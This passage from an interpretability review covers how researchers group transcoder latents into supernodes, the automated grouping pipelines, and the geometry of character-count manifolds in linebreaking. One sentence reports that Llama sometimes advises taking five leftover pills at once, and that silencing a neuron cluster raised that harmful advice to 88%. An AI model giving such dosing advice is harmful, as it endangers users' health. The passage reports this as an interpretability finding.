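Ameisen and colleagues have no fixed rule for grouping latents. Depending on the claim they want to make, they group latents that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar edges. They generally want the members of a supernode to excite each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. A member can be a poor match in other respects. For example, the "Michael Jordan" supernode in another of their graphs includes a latent that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to his name.

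They also tried to automate the grouping by clustering latents according to their decoder vectors or their connections in the graph, but no automatic method covered the range of groupings they needed. One possible reason is that the right grouping depends on the question. Latents for "digital" and "Dutch" would belong together in an explanation that depends on first letters, but not in one about nationality. The groups therefore rest on judgement. The team did not measure how coherent they were and left readers to check.

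Some of the criteria suit manifolds poorly. In the earlier example of a circle covered by eight latents, the target that responds to the vertical coordinate has a virtual weight of 0.71 from L45 and −0.71 from L225. A criterion that favours grouping latents with effects of the same sign would keep these two apart, although they represent different values of the same variable. This seldom matters on a single prompt, where only neighbouring latents are active, but it does when the same group is used across many prompts.

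### The formula for a merged edge

Once the groups exist, the simplified graph needs edges between them. For a source supernode $S$ and a target supernode $T$, Ameisen and colleagues compute

$$E_{S\to T} = \frac{\sum_{t\in T} f_t\, I_t}{\sum_{t\in T} f_t}, \qquad I_t = \sum_{s\in S} A'_{s\to t}$$

Here $s$ runs over the nodes in the source supernode and $t$ over the nodes in the target supernode, $A'_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the edge from $s$ to $t$, and $I_t$ is the total that $t$ receives from the source supernode. As its name "frac_external" suggests, the factor $f_t$ is the fraction of a target node's input that comes from outside its own supernode. The formula therefore adds up the edges from all the source nodes and takes a weighted average over the target nodes.

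The weighting matters when the members of a supernode excite each other. Suppose that a target supernode has two members and that the edges into each node add up to 1. The first member gets all its input from outside the group, 0.6 of it from the source. The second gets 0.8 of its input from the first member and only 0.05 from the source. A plain average would give an edge of 0.33. The weighted average is

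$$\frac{1 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.05}{1 + 0.2} = 0.51$$

which is closer to the source's share at the point where the signal enters the group. Without the weighting, every extra latent that merely passes the signal on would make the source look less important.

### What merging keeps

For the source of an edge, merging is exact. Let the members of group $S$ be at the same layer and token, with activations $a_i$ and decoder directions $d_i$. Together they add the vector

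$$v_S = \sum_{i \in S} a_i\,d_i$$

to the residual stream. The effect of the group on a target latent $t$ with encoder $e_t$ is then

$$v_S^\top J\,e_t = \sum_{i\in S} a_i\,d_i^\top J\,e_t = \sum_{i\in S} A_{i\to t}$$

where $J$ is the frozen linear map from the source's place in the model to the target's. So the effect of the vector equals the sum of the members' edges. (The latents of a cross-layer transcoder add a different vector at each layer, so the group has one such vector per layer, and the same argument applies to each.)

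If one member of the group has an edge of +0.5 into a target latent and another has an edge of −0.5, the edges sum to zero and the target receives no net input from the group. This cancellation happens in the local replacement model, so a zero edge in the graph is correct.

For a tiled curve, the vector $v_S$ also gives the position on the curve. At 30° on the circle, L0 and L45 have activations of 0.37 and 0.71, and their vectors add up to (0.87, 0.50). At 210°, the vectors for L180 and L225 add up to (−0.87, −0.50). The single-latent graphs for these two angles looked like different mechanisms. With a merged node, both graphs show the same circle at different angles, and the edge weight equals the vertical coordinate.

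Merging latents into a single node works only if the graph keeps the vector. In their intervention experiments, Ameisen and colleagues summarise a supernode's state by its total activation, which is a good measure for the three "Digital" latents. On the circle, the total activation is nearly the same at every angle, so it carries almost no information about position.

### What merging loses

A single number fails in a different way when a tiled group is the target of an edge. Suppose the angle on the circle is 22.5°, halfway between L0 and L45, so both latents have an activation of 0.54. The table shows three ways a source node could change these activations, assuming both latents stay above their thresholds.

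| Change to L0 | Change to L45 | Sum of changes | Sum of absolute changes | New angle | New distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 1 | 43.4° | 1.07 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.6° | 1.07 |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | 1 | 1 | 22.5° | 1.92 |

The first two changes move the represented value almost to one neighbour or the other, yet the signed sum is zero in both cases, so pruning the graph by edge weight would remove the edge. The third change has a large sum, but it leaves the angle unchanged and only makes the representation more intense. Halfway between two latents, the signed sum therefore measures the change in intensity but not the change in the represented value.

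Taking absolute values keeps the edge in the graph but does not solve the problem. All three changes get the same weight, so a reader cannot tell an increase in the angle from a decrease, or either from a change in intensity. The supernode formula, which averages over the members, has the same drawback whether or not the edge weights keep their signs.

The single-latent graph contains the missing information as separate edges of −0.5 and +0.5. Merging the two latents into a node with one number makes the description of the change shorter but no longer correct. This is a good tradeoff for the duplicates in the acronym graph, because it doesn't matter which "Digital" latent is active.

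### A node with a position

A node for a whole manifold needs a position as its state, together with an intensity where that varies. The vector $v_S$ supplies both. Its edges also need more than one number. If the active members $j$ of a target group have encoders $e_j$ and decoders $d_j$, the source group contributes

$$x_{S\to T} = \sum_{j \in T} \left(v_S^\top J\,e_j\right) d_j = M\,v_S, \qquad M = \sum_{j\in T} d_j\,e_j^\top J^\top$$

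to the target group's vector. $M$ is a matrix that takes a position on the source manifold to a contribution on the target manifold. When both manifolds lie in planes, it reduces to a table of two rows and two columns. (Thresholds again don't enter into this as long as the same latents stay active.)

Suppose that a model has one circle for the current angle and a later one for the same angle plus 45 degrees. A single-latent graph at 30° shows L0 and L45 feeding two latents of the later circle, and a graph at 210° shows two different latents feeding two others. The matrix is

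$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & -0.71 \\ 0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}$$

in both cases, which is simply a rotation by 45 degrees. No single number could express it. With the ideal activations of the eight-latent example, the matrix is the same all the way round the circle, although the active latents change.

With real encoders, the matrix would change somewhat whenever a latent crossed its threshold, and some computations would not be linear. For example, no single matrix can double the angle of every point on a circle. In such cases the edge must be a more general map from positions to positions, and a matrix describes it only near the current position.

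Latents would also have to be grouped into a manifold node before pruning, because pruning can remove the weaker of two active latents and so shift the position they represent on the manifold. Computing the influence of the whole group, and then keeping or removing it as a unit, would avoid this shift.

Merging latents into one node requires knowing which ones tile the same manifold. Grouping them by hand is slow even for ordinary concepts, and researchers have developed at least three ways to automate it. These methods use different criteria for similarity, which largely determine whether they could find the latents that tile a manifold.

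### Grouping by responses to test prompts

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) motivate their method by citing an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read one graph. They work with Gemma 2 2B and a public cross-layer transcoder. For each graph, a language model identifies the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five short test prompts about them. The pipeline then records where each latent is most active in each test prompt.

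Fixed rules assign each latent a role based on these records. A latent that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the test prompts counts as a detector for that word. A latent in layer 7 or later counts as a "Say X" latent if it peaks on words such as "is" or "the" just before a particular content word. The remaining roles cover latents that respond to a family of related words and latents whose activity is spread over the whole prompt. Latents with the same role and name form a supernode.

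A label based on one prompt can be wrong, and the test prompts can correct it. On "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one latent peaks on "is". Across the test prompts it also peaks on "the" and "as", but always just before "capital", so the pipeline labels it "Say (capital)" instead of treating it as a detector for "is".

The graph for that prompt has 1,182 latents, and the pipeline grouped 458 of them into eight supernodes, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". These supernodes carried 53% of the influence from the input tokens to the output, compared with 30% for a human-made version of the graph. However, the human-made version contained only 21 latents, so the higher figure is mostly due to the pipeline grouping more of the graph.

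Birardi and Paulo's intervention test is better evidence. They suppressed the supernodes for one entity, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model switched to the second entity's answer. For pairs of US states, it switched to the second state's capital in 72.8% of 2,450 cases. The success rate was 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters. With random sets that had the same number of latents in each layer, the rate never exceeded 7.6%.

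These rates are for the best of several attempts at each swap. Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of entity, intermediate step and answer, and searched for a suitable strength when the default failed. The random sets had the same advantages, so comparing the groups with them is fair, but a single intervention chosen in advance would succeed less often. The automatic groups were compared with human-made groups only once, with Austin always the target, and succeeded for 40 of 49 states against 38 for the human-made ones.

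The method groups latents by meaning and, more coarsely, by role. It would probably split a manifold's latents into different groups. For example, latents for Monday and Tuesday peak on different words, so they would get different names. The method would handle a character-count latent even worse, because such a latent peaks on whatever word is at the right distance from the start of the line. Test prompts that varied the count could reveal the pattern, but the naming rule would still be based on words.

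### Grouping by causes and effects

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups units by comparing what activates them and how they affect the output. Its graphs use the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without a sparse dictionary, but the grouping method does not depend on that choice. Each neuron has two lists of numbers on each prompt. One gives each input token's contribution to the neuron's activation, and the other gives the neuron's contribution to each of the model's top candidate outputs.

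The method measures how similar two neurons' lists are by the cosine of the angle between them. Let $\alpha$ be this similarity for the inputs and $\beta$ for the outputs, with negative values set to zero. Their combined similarity on a prompt is the harmonic mean

$$s = \frac{2\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

and the method averages $s$ over all prompts on which both neurons appear in the graph. It then applies spectral clustering, which looks for sets of nodes with strong links inside the set and weak ones outside it. The researchers choose the number of clusters.

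The harmonic mean separates neurons that respond to the same thing but push the output in opposite directions. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of −0.3, an ordinary mean would give 0.3, while this measure gives zero. On questions about state capitals, with 64 clusters, practically none of the pairs within a cluster had entirely opposing effects, compared with 10.3% for k-means, a standard clustering method. But the clusters overlapped a good deal. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when clusters are well separated, was only 0.19.

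The groups have distinct effects. On the Dallas question, Llama gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the "Dallas Texas" cluster to zero reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. In a second study, Arora and colleagues examined a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. Silencing a cluster of 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" raised the rate of harmful advice from 28% to 88%, although about a fifth of the answers became incoherent.

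ADAG groups latents by causal role, which only partly suits a manifold. Two latents whose ranges never overlap might never appear in the same graph, and their similarity would then be zero. Spectral clustering can still join them through a chain of neighbours, from L0 to L45 to L90 and so on, so the method could in principle recover part of a curve. But the chain breaks wherever neighbouring latents affect the output in opposite ways. This is likely at a decision boundary, such as the count at which the next word no longer fits on the line, and that is where a reader would most want a single variable.

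### Grouping by descriptions

The simplest way to group latents is to ask a language model to do it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses GPT-5 mini to describe each latent from five text examples and the output tokens that the latent most promotes and suppresses. The model then proposes groups for the 50 most influential latents, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or removes groups. This costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 latents.

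The pipeline found a supernode for the unstated state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. In two of the other three, the pruned graph contained a suitable latent that the pipeline had missed, and in the third it contained none. Suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely.

Across the 100 graphs, the pipeline placed 60.2% of the transcoder latents in supernodes, compared with 21.6% of the MLP neurons. The lower share may suggest that neurons have less clear meanings, but the neuron graphs were also more than three times as large. On average, the pipeline grouped a similar number of each per graph, 27 latents and 32 neurons.

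Patel and colleagues also compared their supernodes with human-made ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model saw a description of a supernode and had to pick its member from ten latent descriptions. It succeeded for 67% of the human groups and 81% of the automatic ones when the pipeline used only the 50 most influential latents. The automatic groups had an advantage in this test because a language model had formed them from the same kind of description. Both kinds of group scored about 82% when the task was to recognise texts that activate a member.

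The pipeline showed a more serious limit on arithmetic. It produced 1,885 supernodes for about 200 addition prompts, but only 12 named a step in the calculation. Most named a visible token, such as a digit or the plus sign. For 60 + 90, the groups included "year digits" and "plus as 'at least'". Yet the supernodes scored 87% on the description test, where guessing would give 10%. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores show whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals how the model works.

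Ameisen and colleagues grouped addition latents in Haiku by hand, but they had better information, because they had plotted each latent's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots separated latents that depend on the last digits from those that depend on rough size. On 36 + 59, reversing the latents for a first number ending in 6 disrupted the path for the last digit and left the path for size mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Even this team mislabelled latents when it relied on text examples alone. For example, it thought a latent that responds to the digits 6 and 9 represented a sum ending in 5.

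The count latents in the linebreaking study posed the same problem, because text examples rarely reveal the variable that a tiled family of latents shares. Researchers might find such a family without knowing its variable in advance by looking for latents with overlapping activity, but how reliably this works is a separate question.

Neither the interface of Ameisen and colleagues nor any of the three automated pipelines represents a group's state as a position or its edges as matrices. ADAG comes closest because it describes each cluster by its average contributions from many tokens and to many outputs, but these averages describe the cluster's role rather than a position on a curve. The pipelines also form their groups after pruning, which may already have removed weaker members of a manifold. Adding positions and matrices to existing graphs would not require a new dictionary, because both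 can be computed from the activations, encoders and decoders once the groups are known. The alternative is to train dictionaries with multidimensional units, so that the groups exist from the start.

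## The case for describing computation as transformations of manifolds

Once an edge between two manifold nodes is a map from positions to positions, a researcher can describe what the model does by naming the curve that holds each variable and giving the maps that act on it, without mentioning the latents inside the nodes. Gurnee and colleagues described most of the linebreaking mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku this way, after using an attribution graph to identify which variables to look for. In their account, the model counts the characters on the current line, compares the count with the line width to get the characters remaining, and compares that with the length of the next word. The geometric description is an improvement if each step replaces many latents and edges with a shorter description that is still accurate.

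### Why the count curve ripples

The geometric account replaces the activations of the ten count latents with one position on the count curve, which lies in a six-dimensional subspace.

The curve resembles a helix in its three main directions and twists in a more complicated way in the next three. The average activations for neighbouring counts point in similar directions, but as the counts get further apart, their similarity becomes negative and then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing", after the oscillation that follows a sharp peak in signal processing.

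Ringing follows from a shortage of dimensions. Ideally, each count would be similar to its immediate neighbours and unrelated to every other count. A model could achieve this with 150 dimensions, one for each count, but not with six. The best approximation in fewer dimensions keeps the parts of the pattern that vary slowly and drops the rest. If the values lie around a circle and their similarity depends only on how far apart they are, those parts are waves. With five dimensions and equal weights, which is nearly right when the ideal peak is very narrow, the code for the value at angle $t$ is

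$$v(t) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\left(1,\ \sqrt2\cos t,\ \sqrt2\sin t,\ \sqrt2\cos 2t,\ \sqrt2\sin 2t\right)$$

and the similarity of two values separated by an angle $\Delta$ is

$$v(t)\cdot v(t+\Delta) = \frac{1 + 2\cos\Delta + 2\cos 2\Delta}{5}$$

This equals 1 at zero separation, falls to zero at 72° and to −0.25 at about 104°, then rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. The faster wave, which completes two turns while the slower one completes one, makes the curve ripple. It also places neighbouring values 1.4 times as far apart as on a plain circle of the same radius, and a third wave increases this to 2 times.

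Ripples also appeared in a simulation without being built in. Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each one attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve. In three dimensions, the same procedure produced a curve shaped like the seam of a baseball, which Modell and colleagues had found in representations of colours, dates and years.

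The real count curve has two ends, and its resolution falls as the count grows, so it is not a circle. Waves still describe it well. They explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which by definition explain as much variance as that many directions can.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace similar ripples to the training text. They observed that how often two months or two years appear near each other depends mainly on the time between them. They then proved that word embeddings (vectors learned only from such co-occurrences) must vary as waves along their principal directions. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the wave with frequency $k_n$ has amplitude

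$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2 k_n^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how slowly it falls off. Slow waves are the largest, so a plot of the first two directions shows a plain circle or arc, and the ripples appear only in further directions. The months kept their circle even when the researchers deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another, because many other words, such as "ski", also depend on the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including those of a sphere.

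This theory does not apply directly to character counts, because no word in the text names the current count. But the mathematics is nearly the same, because in both cases the similarity of two values depends only on the distance between them, and a limited number of dimensions can represent only the slowest waves. Word statistics produce this pattern of similarity for the months, while the need to tell neighbouring values apart probably produces it for the count.

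### Rotating one curve onto another

At newline tokens, a second curve represents the width of the line that has just ended. To detect that the current line is nearly full, the model has to compare a position on one curve with a position on the other. The geometric account describes this comparison as a rotation instead of a table of latent pairs.

A plain circle shows how this works. Let each character correspond to 2 degrees, so that a count of $i$ lies at angle $2i$ and a line width of $k$ at angle $2k$. Suppose that an attention head's QK matrix rotates the count forward by 12 degrees, or six characters, before taking the inner product with the width. The attention score is then

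$$S(i,k) = \cos\!\big(2^\circ\,(k - i - 6)\big)$$

which is largest when exactly six characters remain, whatever the line width. With a one-dimensional code, the count is just a distance $i$ along some direction, and the width a distance $k$. A matrix can only rescale these distances, so the score is proportional to the product $i \times k$.

| Count | Line width | Characters remaining | Score on the circle | One-dimensional product |
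|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 0.88 | 1,500 |
| 44 | 50 | 6 | 1.00 | 2,200 |
| 44 | 100 | 56 | −0.17 | 4,400 |
| 94 | 100 | 6 | 1.00 | 9,400 |

The product is twice as large for a 100-character line that is less than half full as for a 50-character line that is about to end. At any fixed width, it grows with the count, so it has no peak, and no single threshold works for every width.

This argument, which Gurnee and colleagues use to explain why the count needs more than one dimension, is slightly too strong. If the residual stream also contains a component with a constant value, a head can multiply the count by that constant and the constant by the width to compute the difference $i-k$ from two straight-line codes. This score would rise steadily toward the end of the line, which might be enough to detect that the end is near, but it could not peak at a chosen distance.

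Their second argument, about resolution, is harder to rebut. A straight line with 150 distinguishable counts needs either very long vectors for the highest counts or very small steps between neighbours. Normalisation makes this worse because it rescales every vector to a similar length, so only the angles between vectors distinguish them. Seen from the origin, a straight line covers at most 180 degrees, or an average of 1.2 degrees per count. A curve that bends through several dimensions can cover more than 180 degrees in total.

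A rotation can still move values along the rippled curve. Moving a value forward by an angle $\delta$ turns the first wave by $\delta$ and the second by $2\delta$, and one matrix can do both, so it slides the whole curve along itself. Most high-curvature curves, including those from the simulation, do not allow this, so the wave-like form matters to the explanation. Ripples also sharpen the peak. In the example above, the score five characters from the best match is 1.5% lower on a plain circle, 3% lower with two waves and 6% lower with three. The ripples create weaker secondary peaks too, but these do little harm because the softmax gives the most weight to the highest scores.

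To check whether Haiku does something like this, Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers for each count and each line width and compared their directions. In the residual stream, each count's direction was most similar to that of the equal line width, but the cosine similarity never exceeded about 0.25. Boundary heads are attention heads that activate the boundary-detecting latents. When the researchers passed the count directions through one boundary head's query matrix and the width directions through its key matrix, the best matches had a similarity close to 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no pattern.

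This is good evidence for the rotation because it comes from the head's weights and covers the whole range of widths, whereas an attribution graph shows only one combination of count and width. It also explains how the head can handle separators other than newlines, such as the vertical bars in a table. The QK circuit supplies the offset, and the OV circuit separately copies whatever kind of separator the head finds.

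### Why Haiku uses several boundary heads

A single boundary head gives a poor estimate of the characters remaining. A cosine is flat near its peak, so the score barely changes where the head attends most strongly. The cosine is also symmetrical, so a head with an offset of 11 characters would give the same score with 5 characters remaining as with 17, since both are six away from the peak. One of Haiku's boundary heads has this problem at these two distances, so the model could not use that head alone to determine whether a nine-character word would fit.

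Haiku has three boundary heads with different offsets in the same layer. Gurnee and colleagues measured where the output of each one changes most:

| Head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, which makes sense if the head copies roughly the same vector from the newline each time and the attention weight determines only how much of it to add. The three heads' lines point in different directions, and their outputs change at different distances from the end of the line of text. The sum of the outputs is a curve in two dimensions with fairly even spacing, so every distance in the relevant range is distinguishable. Two dimensions capture 92% of the variance in this representation. It needs fewer dimensions than the full count because the analysis covers fewer than 40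 distances instead of 150.

The graph represents this step with a family of boundary-detecting latents, each active over a limited range of distances, and the edges that run to them from the newline through the three heads. The geometric account needs only three vectors and the three attention weights that scale them. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers also correctly predicted from this account that others must exist, because one head could not supply the curvature in the combined output. They have since found similar sets of about three heads in several layers.

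### One plane for the final decision

The model must now compute whether the next word fits. A newline is correct when the next word and the space before it need more characters than remain on the line. For example, "aluminum" needs 9 characters with its space, but only 8 remain.

About 90% of the way through the model, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each number of characters remaining and for each length of the next token, both from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lay on gently curved lines in nearly perpendicular subspaces. This arrangement makes the comparison easy. Write the combined activation as $r_i + w_j$, where $r_i$ represents $i$ characters remaining and $w_j$ a next word of length $j$. If the two are perpendicular, one direction $n$ can decrease along the first line and increase along the second, so that approximately

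$$n\cdot(r_i + w_j) = j - i$$

A newline is correct whenever the next word's length minus the number of characters remaining is positive. A plane with normal vector $n$ separates the cases that need a newline from those that don't. This separation would be impossible if both quantities increased along the same direction. A 9-character word with 8 characters remaining and an 8-character word with 9 remaining would both add up to 17, although only the first needs a newline.

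The plane replaces the two families of late latents that raise or lower the probability of a newline. On ordinary text, it separated positions where the line should break from positions where it shouldn't with an AUC of 0.91. Some errors arise because the plane uses only three dimensions, and others because Haiku misjudges the next word.

The evidence is weaker here than for the rotation. An AUC of 0.91 shows that the information is available in a convenient form, but not that the model uses this plane. The researchers did not test this by intervening on the plane. They also say that the full mechanism must be more complicated, since many words span several tokens and the model has to use the length of the whole word.

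They considered a more general mechanism in which the model moves probability to the newline from every word that is too long. To test this, they compared Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines. If the model did only this, the words that still fitted would keep their relative probabilities, but the two sets of predictions were quite different.

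### How attention heads build the curve

The hardest part to explain was how Haiku constructs the count curve. The graph shows this step as edges from the token-length latents on each word to the count latents on later words, but many attention heads construct the curve together.

The computation starts from the length of each token, which the token embeddings already represent. The average embeddings for token lengths from 1 to 14 characters lie roughly on a circle in two directions and oscillate in a third. These three directions together capture 70% of the variance.

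The simplest way to count would be with one head that normally attends to the last newline. Let each of the $m$ tokens after the newline take a fixed share $\alpha$ of the attention and contribute its length $c_j$ along a direction $d$, while the newline contributes nothing. The head's output is then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha\, c_j\, d = \alpha\, C\, d$$

where $C$ is the character count. This works only until the attention runs out, after $1/\alpha$ tokens, and it gives a straight line instead of a curve.

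Haiku's heads work more roughly, and each covers only part of the line. One head in the first layer attends almost entirely to the newline for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight. While it attends to the newline, it adds to the directions for character counts of 5 to 20 and suppresses those for 30 to 80, which makes sense because a few tokens rarely add up to 30 characters. Once it stops attending to the newline, its default estimate is 40 characters, or about eight tokens of five characters each. Tokens shorter than four characters shift this estimate towards 10 to 35, and tokens of five or more characters raise it. When the head's attention is split between the newline and other tokens, it mixes the two estimates in proportion to its attention.

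Other heads work the same way but shift their attention away from the newline at different points. In the first layer, each head's output again lies almost on a straight line. Suppose one head's output grows along a horizontal axis as the count goes from 0 to 40, and another's grows along a vertical axis as the count goes from 30 to 80. Their sum moves right and then turns upwards. Adding more heads and directions produces the twisting curve.

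Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. The second-layer heads can add more curvature because their inputs are already curved, and they use the first layer's estimate to refine the count. The ringing becomes stronger as the model sharpens its estimate over the first four layers, as expected if the ringing comes from squeezing narrow peaks into few dimensions.

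Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this account because attention heads affected the count representation four times as much. Geometry makes the counting algorithm easier to picture, but it still has to be described head by head. Geometry shortens the description more for the boundary heads, where a single rotation covers all pairs of count and width.

### Changing the count

The researchers used two kinds of intervention to test whether the model uses the six-dimensional count subspace. In the first, they removed the main directions of the subspace from the activations at one early layer and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions. Removing the count directions had a large effect only where the next token was a newline.

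Removing a whole subspace can be risky because the model may store unrelated features in the same directions. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the risk is lower here because the count is active on almost every token, which leaves little room for other features in its subspace. Removing it had only a small effect on other predictions, which supports their argument.

The second intervention changed the count instead of removing it. The final word of the "aluminum" prompt has a count of 42. To make the model treat it as some other count $c$, they replaced its activation $a$ with

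$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation over all tokens with that count. They did this at three neighbouring early layers, and they also changed the previous word, "also", to a count six lower so that the two would be consistent. Sweeping $c$ over a range of values changed whether the model broke the line. Changing only the part of the activation inside the six-dimensional subspace was enough to produce the effect.

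Both experiments gave similar results for the characters remaining. Removing the two-dimensional subspace mainly damaged newline prediction, and substituting average vectors raised or lowered the probability of a newline on the "aluminum" prompt. These results show that the model reads the two quantities from the subspaces that the geometric account identifies. They don't test the rotation itself, so the main evidence for it is still the weights of the boundary heads.

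### A visual illusion for a language model

The team also tried to make the counting mechanism miscount. They examined the counting heads in other kinds of text and found that some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one sometimes attend to "@@" instead. This string is a delimiter in git diffs (records of changes to code), where it can make sense to start counting from the delimiter instead of the newline.

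They therefore inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. As expected, the heads divided their attention between the newline and "@@", and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a newline. To test whether any odd string would do the same, they inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same two positions. Most had a moderate effect, and a newline usually remained the most likely prediction. A few had a much larger effect, and most of these were also common in code, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". In general, strings that drew more attention away from the newline disrupted the prediction more.

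The illusion also occurred when the prompt asked the model directly to compare the lengths of two lines. The model tended to judge a line containing "@@" by the length of the text after it, regardless of the order of the options.

This is a good test because the researchers predicted a failure that people would be unlikely to guess from the model's normal behaviour. But it confirms only the role of particular attention heads in measuring from the newline. The researchers based their prediction on where those heads attend, and would have predicted the same failure if the count lay on a straight line.

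### Circles that a model does not rotate

Linebreaking could be an unusually favourable case. In other tasks, researchers have found a simple shape in a model's activations and then discovered that the model computes the answer differently from what the shape suggested.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by first adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converting 14 to February. The model represents months on a circle, but it does not find the answer by moving six steps around it. The researchers located small subspaces that carry the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer, and copied the contents of these subspaces from one prompt to another. At the last token, the model combines the two inputs in the MLP of layer 18. The circle of months could not be reliably recovered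 at that token until layers 22 to 25.

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that mix tasks. Copying the intermediate result of the August question into an ordinary addition prompt made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Across all such experiments with months, the model gave the expected sum, with or without the extra hundred, more than 60% of the time. The same mechanism also handles weekdays and hours, and it relies on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

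This is consistent with the experiments by Engels and colleagues, who changed the model's answer by moving a weekday around its circle. They altered the representation at the weekday's own token, which changed the day the model started from. The circle can represent that starting day even if the model does the addition elsewhere.

Addition can still be described geometrically, though with different circles from the one researchers first noticed. Feucht and colleagues found that the model represents the sum on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The neurons fall into groups, and each group computes the position on one circle. A curve in the activations is only a candidate for part of the computation until someone finds the component that acts on it, as the boundary head does in linebreaking.

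Bassi and Tomar looked for heads that transform curves in four other tasks and found mixed results. They scored each head by how much its query matrix changes the distances between the average activations for different values. For the nesting depth of brackets, the changes were small in all three models, with scores of at most 0.13. For indentation in Python code, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3 4B, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in two Gemma 2 models. The Qwen heads that scored highest kept the indentation levels in order. For the order of magnitude of numbers, Qwen also had a high score, 0.72, but the heads did not keep the magnitudes in order.

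These scores do not show how common rotations are, because a perfect rotation leaves every distance unchanged and would score zero. A low score therefore cannot rule out a head like Haiku's. A high score shows that a head reshapes the curve, but not whether the reshaping is useful. A more direct test would compare two curves after applying the query and key matrices to them, as in the linebreaking study.

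### Costs and gaps

Gurnee and colleagues say their geometric account of linebreaking took a lot of researcher time, and they call it an existence proof rather than a general recipe. They had to choose each variable, create text in which it varied, label every token with its value, and study the attention heads that act on the resulting curve. T-Tech was later able to reuse the same set-up on open models, but a new task would need new variables and labels.

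This restricts the method to quantities that someone already knows how to measure. The full explanation therefore uses curves for the counts and latents for the choice of word, and combines the two at the final decision.

Some parts of the counting mechanism also remain unexplained. The earlier lines of a document usually differ slightly in length, and the model must combine these lengths into one estimate of the line width. It might take the longest line or give more weight to recent ones, but Gurnee and colleagues did not determine which. They found only that the heads that measure whole lines partly differ from those that count along the current line. They also did not study how the model allows for uncertainty in its count, what it does when several plausible next words have different lengths, or how it adapts when a document's line width changes.

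More of the same work might close several of these gaps, but the method requires choosing the variables in advance. The researchers therefore call for unsupervised methods that could find feature manifolds without a list of variables to look for, just as sparse dictionaries already find single latents.

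## The case for replacement models with multidimensional units

Merging latents and fitting curves both happen after a dictionary is trained. By then the dictionary has split the character count across ten latents, and researchers have to find all ten or identify the variable they share. Some researchers argue for changing the training instead, by building dictionaries from units with several dimensions. One such unit could represent a whole circle or apply one rule to every point on it.

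So far, researchers have worked on the edges and nodes of a graph separately. For the edges, they train units that apply a matrix to their input instead of adding a fixed vector. For the nodes, they train units that cover a subspace instead of a single direction.

### Adding two days with one matrix

Place the seven days evenly around a circle, with Monday at 0° and each later day another 51.4° along. Adding two days then moves every point forward by 102.9°, which takes a single matrix:

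$$R = \begin{pmatrix} \cos 102.9^\circ & -\sin 102.9^\circ \\ \sin 102.9^\circ & \cos 102.9^\circ \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.22 & -0.97 \\ 0.97 & -0.22 \end{pmatrix}$$

Monday, at (1, 0), moves to (−0.22, 0.97), which is Wednesday's position. Saturday, at 257.1°, moves to 360°, which is Monday's position, so the end of the week needs no extra rule.

A transcoder latent cannot apply a matrix, because it adds the same direction whenever it is active. The sparsest way for a transcoder to add two days to a weekday is a lookup table with seven latents, in which one turns Monday into Wednesday, another turns Tuesday into Thursday, and so on. Four latents at right angles could also reproduce the rotation, but the sparsity penalty favours the lookup table.

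The difference grows when the number of days varies. For the 49 weekday questions that Engels and colleagues used, a lookup table needs 49 latents, one for each combination of starting day and number of days, while seven rotations cover every combination.

The general formula shows why rotations help here. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) writes addition on a circle as a map from two positions to a third. If the first number lies at angle $u$ and the second at angle $v$, the sum lies at

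$$(\cos u\cos v - \sin u\sin v,\;\; \cos u\sin v + \sin u\cos v)$$

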